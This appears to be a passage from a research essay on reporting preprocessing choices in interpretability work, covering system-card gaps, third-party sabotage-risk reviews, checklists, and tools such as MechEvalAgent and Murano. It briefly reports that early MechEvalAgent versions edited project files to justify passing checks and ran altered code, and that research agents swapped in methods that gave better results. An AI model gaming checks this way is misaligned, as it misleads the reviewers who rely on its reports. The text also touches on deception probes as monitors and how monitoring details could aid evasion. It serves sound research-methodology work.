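This structure makes the overall conclusion less sensitive to any one experiment, but readers still can't tell how much it would change if an experiment failed. Other evidence can matter more. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic attributes its increased uncertainty to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the company's current rating of misalignment risk as low, but complains that its risk ratings in general come down to "vibes" after it has gathered the data.

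Developers also have reasons to withhold details. An exact layer number can reveal something about a model's architecture, and a full description of a monitoring method could help someone evade it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the card's main results depend on internal or proprietary methods, and that this is common in the industry. It also finds that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare and whether test data leaked into training.

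These reasons apply to some details more than others. For example, a steering strength given as a fraction of the average activation norm would reveal very little about the architecture. The Sonnet 4.5 card does not explain why it omits the strength, and its authors may not have expected readers to need it.

### What outsiders can check

When a model and its SAEs are public, outsiders can often work around a missing detail, as Delisle and Tan did by trying several values for Qwen-Scope's unreported cutoff. People outside Anthropic with ordinary access to Sonnet 4.5 cannot do this, because they receive text but no activations and cannot steer the model. The model's system card identifies its "fake or suspicious content" feature as number 462980, but outsiders cannot use that number to locate the feature without the dictionary.

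Outsiders could use the published prompt pairs to build similar vectors in an open model. This would test whether the method works elsewhere and how sensitive it is to prompt wording. As with Jacopin's rhyme experiments, though, a different result might be due to the different model rather than an error in the original work.

Independent evaluators can get more access, but the amount varies. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 using ordinary programmatic access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their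 conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

Other reviews have had access to more information. METR asked follow-up questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and received additional nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to nonpublic information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations.

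An evaluator could fill most of the gaps in the table with access to documents and staff alone. They could ask for the layer, the steering strength, the number of garbled transcripts and the tokens used to compute the average norm, then publish a judgment without revealing confidential details.

Finding out whether those choices changed the result would require new runs. Evaluators could specify the experiment and supervise Anthropic's staff as they ran it, without needing a copy of the weights. The runs could, for example, use three steering strengths and include random vectors matched to the length of each contrast vector. Anthropic would only need to release the rates of misbehaviour and garbled output. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would know whether the 8 to 9 percent figure depended on the steering strength Anthropic chose.

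## What a report should state

A few sentences would fill most of the gaps in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, and many research papers have similar gaps. Conferences already have general reporting standards, and researchers have proposed others for interpretability, but none lists the preprocessing choices readers need to know. Authors can follow these standards and still leave out, for example, which tokens they averaged.

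### Existing standards and proposals

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, complete a 16-question checklist, which Delisle and Tan include at the end of their SAE paper. One question is whether the authors have disclosed everything needed to reproduce their main results "to the extent that it affects the main claims". Authors can honestly answer yes after leaving out a step they believe is harmless, and they may never learn that the step matters unless they test it.

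Another question concerns experimental details such as data splits, hyperparameters, how the authors chose them, and the type of optimizer. These examples suit papers about training models, but a researcher could report all of them for a probe without mentioning which tokens the probe averaged over.

Under the checklist's guidance on error bars, authors should name the source of variation, such as the random initialization, but an interval across five seeds does not show what would happen with a different ablation value. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed runs. This is the closest the checklist comes to covering the alternatives authors tried, but an amount of compute does not identify them.

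Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Suppose that patching an attention head changes a model's answer. To conclude that the head is part of the normal mechanism, researchers have to assume that the patch did not activate a parallel pathway that is usually dormant. A large effect does not test this assumption. Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, where authors conventionally state such assumptions at the start of a paper. They propose five requirements:

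1. Make clear in the abstract whether the main claim is causal or only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

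To show that the gap exists, they coded ten well-known papers, including the original name-completion study and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Two people then independently coded 30 papers with the same scheme.

| What they coded | Result for the ten papers | Coders' agreement on 30 papers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit, 8 implicit, none with a stated basis | 80% | 0.56 |
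| Assumptions in the main text | 6 partly discussed, 4 not stated, none in a dedicated section | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test that could disprove an assumption | 3 partial, 7 none | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score used in place of an assumption | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

The ten-paper audit had a single coder, and Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so its counts do not estimate how common the gaps are. In the larger audit of 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no dedicated sections on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely reveal one. The count of papers that used a validation score in place of an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

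A paper could meet all five requirements without describing its preprocessing. For example, it could discuss dormant pathways carefully but omit the number of reference prompts in its mean ablation, even though that number changed the score of the name-completion circuit. The fourth requirement would still work well for preprocessing choices too, because it makes authors show what would change their conclusion.

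*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same neural network mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop reporting guidelines on a shared platform, and propose no specific rules themselves. People would also use the platform to post replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit in a paper. Software would trace each claim back to its evidence and assumptions, and alert people following the claim if an assumption proved false.

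The platform does not exist yet and would depend on volunteers. Tracing would also require authors to have reported their preprocessing choices. If researchers discovered that a common way of centering distorts results, they could flag only the affected papers whose authors had described how they centered.

Lan and colleagues cite precedents including MIAME, a 2001 biology standard that lists the minimum information authors must report about a microarray experiment. They want interpretability guidelines to be similarly minimal. Their examples are broad and include trying activation patching on several kinds of prompts and running a method on a random model to confirm that it finds nothing.

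### Why released code is not enough

A report may still need a written record of its choices when the code, which contains all of them, is released. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested how well released code can replace that record in interpretability. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a project's text, runs its code and completes a yes-or-no checklist. The checks cover whether the results support the claims, whether the code runs and an independent rerun gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to new models, data or tasks.

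The evaluation covered 30 projects. An AI research agent produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten answering open questions. The other ten were repositories from published work by human researchers. Over 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one check of whether the claims, plan and results were consistent with each other.

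These rates do not mean that 90 percent of the results were wrong, because an item counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs, and one of the code checks was for redundant code, which the human reviewers often judged more leniently. Most of the projects were also AI-generated, so the rates are weak evidence about published papers.

One failure came directly from an unreported choice. The research agent had replicated a study of how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms and reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit. When MechEvalAgent reran the experiment from the plan and code, it got 0.72, about 9 percent higher. The original code had scored only the first 20 examples, but the agent's written account didn't mention this, so MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human reviewer, who had the same checklist, did not report the discrepancy.

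Readers could find the choice in the code, but only if they noticed one short expression. They also could not tell whether the agent used 20 examples to save time, kept the number from an early test, or chose it after seeing the scores.

Code can also be incomplete. One human-written repository for a method of erasing concepts from a model lacked the code for the paper's probing and robustness experiments. Another included a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket.

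Automated checks like these could make examining code more practical. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers found, plus 51 they missed. The reviewers averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-written ones. But early versions sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and the system occasionally ran an altered copy of the code. The checks also don't cover changes in preprocessing, so a project could pass all of them even if its finding depended on centering.

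Better tools can make these choices easier to find in code. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework in which an experiment is an ordered list of steps, such as recording activations, computing a steering vector and measuring its effect. Each step declares its inputs and outputs. Model components have standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query projection of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token.

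One replication used Murano to repeat a 2024 study that steered LLaMA-2-13B between judging statements true and false. The workflow specifies that the activations come from layer 14 at each statement's final token, the vector is an unscaled difference of means, and steering applies to layers 8 to 14 at the two positions around the final period. Adding the vector to false statements covered 88 percent of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, compared with 85 percent in the original. Subtracting it from true statements covered 98 percent, compared with 97. Probe accuracy matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

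Murano catches some mistakes because it stops if a step's input is missing or has the wrong declared type. But this check misses a mean taken over the wrong tokens, which has the same type as a mean over the right ones. Murano also skips results it has no method for saving, and each step holds its own settings, so readers need the script as well as the saved results. Neither records why the researchers made a choice or what else they tried.

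### A record of preprocessing choices

The table below is a template for the record, with an example in the right-hand column. The example is the GPT-2 experiment in which Delisle and Tan found that an SAE's most important features recur least across training runs. Nearly all the example's values come from the paper's appendices.

| Field | What to state | Entry for the GPT-2 experiment |
|---|---|---|
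| Model and checkpoint | Exact version, numerical precision, software versions | GPT-2 with 12 layers, run in float16; SAEs trained in float32; software versions not found in the methods appendix |
| Site and layer | Layer number, how layers are counted, point within the layer | Layer 6, counting from 0; after attention and the MLP, before the next layer's normalization |
| Tokens | Dataset, text length, special tokens, padding, every exclusion and its cutoff | 5 million from the WikiText-103 training set; texts cut at 128 tokens; padding dropped; first and special tokens kept |
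| Set behind each mean | Which tokens went into each mean, covariance or principal component | Mean: all 5 million; dominant direction: the first 50,000, after subtracting that mean |
| Scaling | Formula and constants; whether the scores are in scaled or original units | None, so scores are in original units |
| Baseline | Replacement value, and the run used for comparison | Feature strength set to zero; comparison with the model running on the intact SAE |
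| Strength | Length of the added vector relative to the average activation norm, and the tokens in that average | Does not apply to SAE training |
| How chosen | Default, theoretical reason or search; for a search, the data used | Layer: halfway through each of the ten models; reason not found in the methods appendix |
| Alternatives tried | Every option run, including failures, with its effect on the result | Other layers, dictionary sizes, sparsity levels, normalization, whitening, norm filtering and token exclusions |

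Most entries fit on one line, but some would be hard to guess if they were left out. Without the note on counting, "layer 6" could mean the sixth layer or the seventh. Readers would probably also assume that the mean and the dominant direction were computed from the same tokens, when one used 100 times as many as the other.

The scaling field matters more for the alternatives. Delisle and Tan reversed each transformation before measuring the error. They also state that, for whitening, they added one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to the eigenvalues. Sarawatula and Klindt had not stated the constant they used.

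The strength of an intervention can change its success rate. When the researchers used SAE features to make GPT-2 switch between "is" and "are", the success rate for their corrected ranking was 9 percent with the feature values copied at normal strength, 0 percent at half strength, and 49 percent at double strength. They report these multipliers but not the length of the resulting change relative to the activations.

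A report is also a good place to state known errors. Delisle and Tan's original code counted how often each feature fired over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000. Their intended cutoff for keeping a feature was a firing rate of 0.001, but the actual cutoff was therefore about 0.00094. They kept the resulting selection and explained the error, so anyone reproducing the work can apply the same cutoff.

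For any experiment with a penalty, a report should give the full loss, including what it sums or averages over. Even a careful record can leave this out. Delisle and Tan report two experiments on GPT-2 that add a penalty of 0.3 on feature strength. In one, about 63 features remain active per token, and 95 percent of the top 50 recur in another run. In the other, an average of 0.05 features are active, and outside the dominant direction the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. The listed differences between the two setups do not obviously explain these results. One experiment may have summed the squared error over GPT-2's 768 dimensions while the other averaged it. Averaging would make the same penalty 768 times stronger relative to the error.

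### How much testing a claim needs

Every published result needs disclosure, which can be brief. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

$$S_h = \frac{A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + \dots + A_h(n, n-1)}{n-1},$$

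where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the token before it. Trott notes that the sum starts with the second token in order to exclude the first. A footnote adds that dividing by each head's attention to the current token gave similar results for when the heads emerge in training, but not for where in the model they are. It also explains the choice of the simpler score, which does not depend on an arbitrary baseline.

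Trott explains in a few sentences what he excluded, what the alternative was, which conclusion the alternative affected and why he rejected it. The formula also shows that the calculation still includes the second token's attention to the first. First tokens often attract attention regardless of content, so someone working with very short sentences might want to exclude that term too.

Claims that other researchers will build on also need sensitivity tests, in which the authors change the choices most likely to matter and report the new results. Which choices these are depends on the method:

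| Method | Choices to vary first |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised probe | Groups used for centering, token read |
| Deception probe | Contrasting prompts, rule for combining tokens, alarm threshold |
| Attribution | Baseline |
| Circuit analysis | Replacement value, nodes or edges, circuit size |
| Sparse autoencoder | Extreme tokens, type of centering, random seed |
| Steering | Strength, token positions, layer |

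With three choices and three options for each, changing one choice at a time takes seven runs, including the original, while testing every combination takes 27. If the authors suspect that two choices interact, as centering and dropping the first token can, they should add a run that changes both.

A sensitivity test that changes the result can make a paper more informative, even if it weakens the paper's claim. Delisle and Tan's test of other layers in Pythia-1.4B is a good example. Of the top 50 features, 14 percent recurred in another run at layer 3, 8 percent at layer 12, and 96 percent at layer 23, the last layer. The dominant direction held about 93 percent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 percent at layer 23. The test shows where the original finding stops applying and supports the proposed cause.

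A full multiverse analysis makes sense when a safety decision depends on the claim, so that someone would deploy, restrict or monitor a model differently if the claim were false. The developer could use the sensitivity tests to narrow the options. For a steering experiment, three strengths, two layers, three pairs of contrasting prompts and two rules for token positions give 36 specifications, far fewer than the 18,480 that Mahale planned for GPT-2. Someone other than the developer should approve the list of specifications before the runs begin, and the report should include those that failed.

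Decision-makers need the worst result and the settings that produced it, as well as the share of specifications that agree, which Mahale's proposed filing rule uses. Suppose a deception probe works under 34 of 36 specifications but fails under the two that most resemble real use. Agreement is 94 percent, but the probe would be a poor monitor. If the settings behind the worst result are unrealistic, the developer can explain why, and others can judge the explanation.

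### Cost, bad defaults and false confidence

Filling in the record takes little effort, because researchers already have nearly all the values in their code. It could even save time for readers, who would not have to search long appendices (Delisle and Tan's paper has more than 60 tables). Sensitivity tests take more effort, but many of them reuse a trained probe or SAE. Delisle and Tan's recorded evaluations of model loss and simple baselines took between 2 and 28 minutes per model. Tests that require retraining can take much more compute, and a small academic group may only have the resources for one or two. The group can still say which choices it did not test. Running a full multiverse would mostly be the job of developers, who have larger budgets and make the decisions that call for one.

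Standards can also spread bad practices. A standard that required researchers to subtract the mean before training an SAE would have increased the number of dead features in three of the models that Simon and colleagues tested. The record reduces this risk because it requires authors to describe their method, not to use a particular one. To address the worry that standards restrict research, Lan and colleagues would similarly keep guidelines minimal, require evidence for each one, and let the community remove any that prove arbitrary.

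Authors may still copy the entries from a well-known paper to avoid questions from reviewers, and the copied values would then become a default. The field for alternatives helps a little, since an author who only copied a value has nothing to write there.

Reviewers cannot easily check whether the list of alternatives is complete. An author could try ten baselines and report only two. Such omissions may be easier to detect when AI agents do the research, because agents can keep a full log that reviewers could compare with the list. Bai and colleagues already compare an agent's original plan with its code to catch cases where it replaced a method with one that gave better results.

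A more basic worry is that a complete record could make a fragile finding look reliable. Lin and Liu's proposal has the same problem, and they admit that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. They want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones. For preprocessing, reviewers could treat an entry such as "standard normalization" as missing. Authors can instead write, for example, "We subtracted the mean over all tokens and did not test alternatives", which tells readers the method without implying that the result is robust.

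Lin and Liu's requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, so authors could avoid them by rewording their claims. A paper should include a preprocessing record whether or not it makes causal claims, because descriptive results such as a probe's accuracy can depend on preprocessing just as much.

Disclosing preprocessing choices is most useful when other people can run the sensitivity tests that a report leaves out, as they can for an open model. If the weights are private, the developer should include those tests in its own report.
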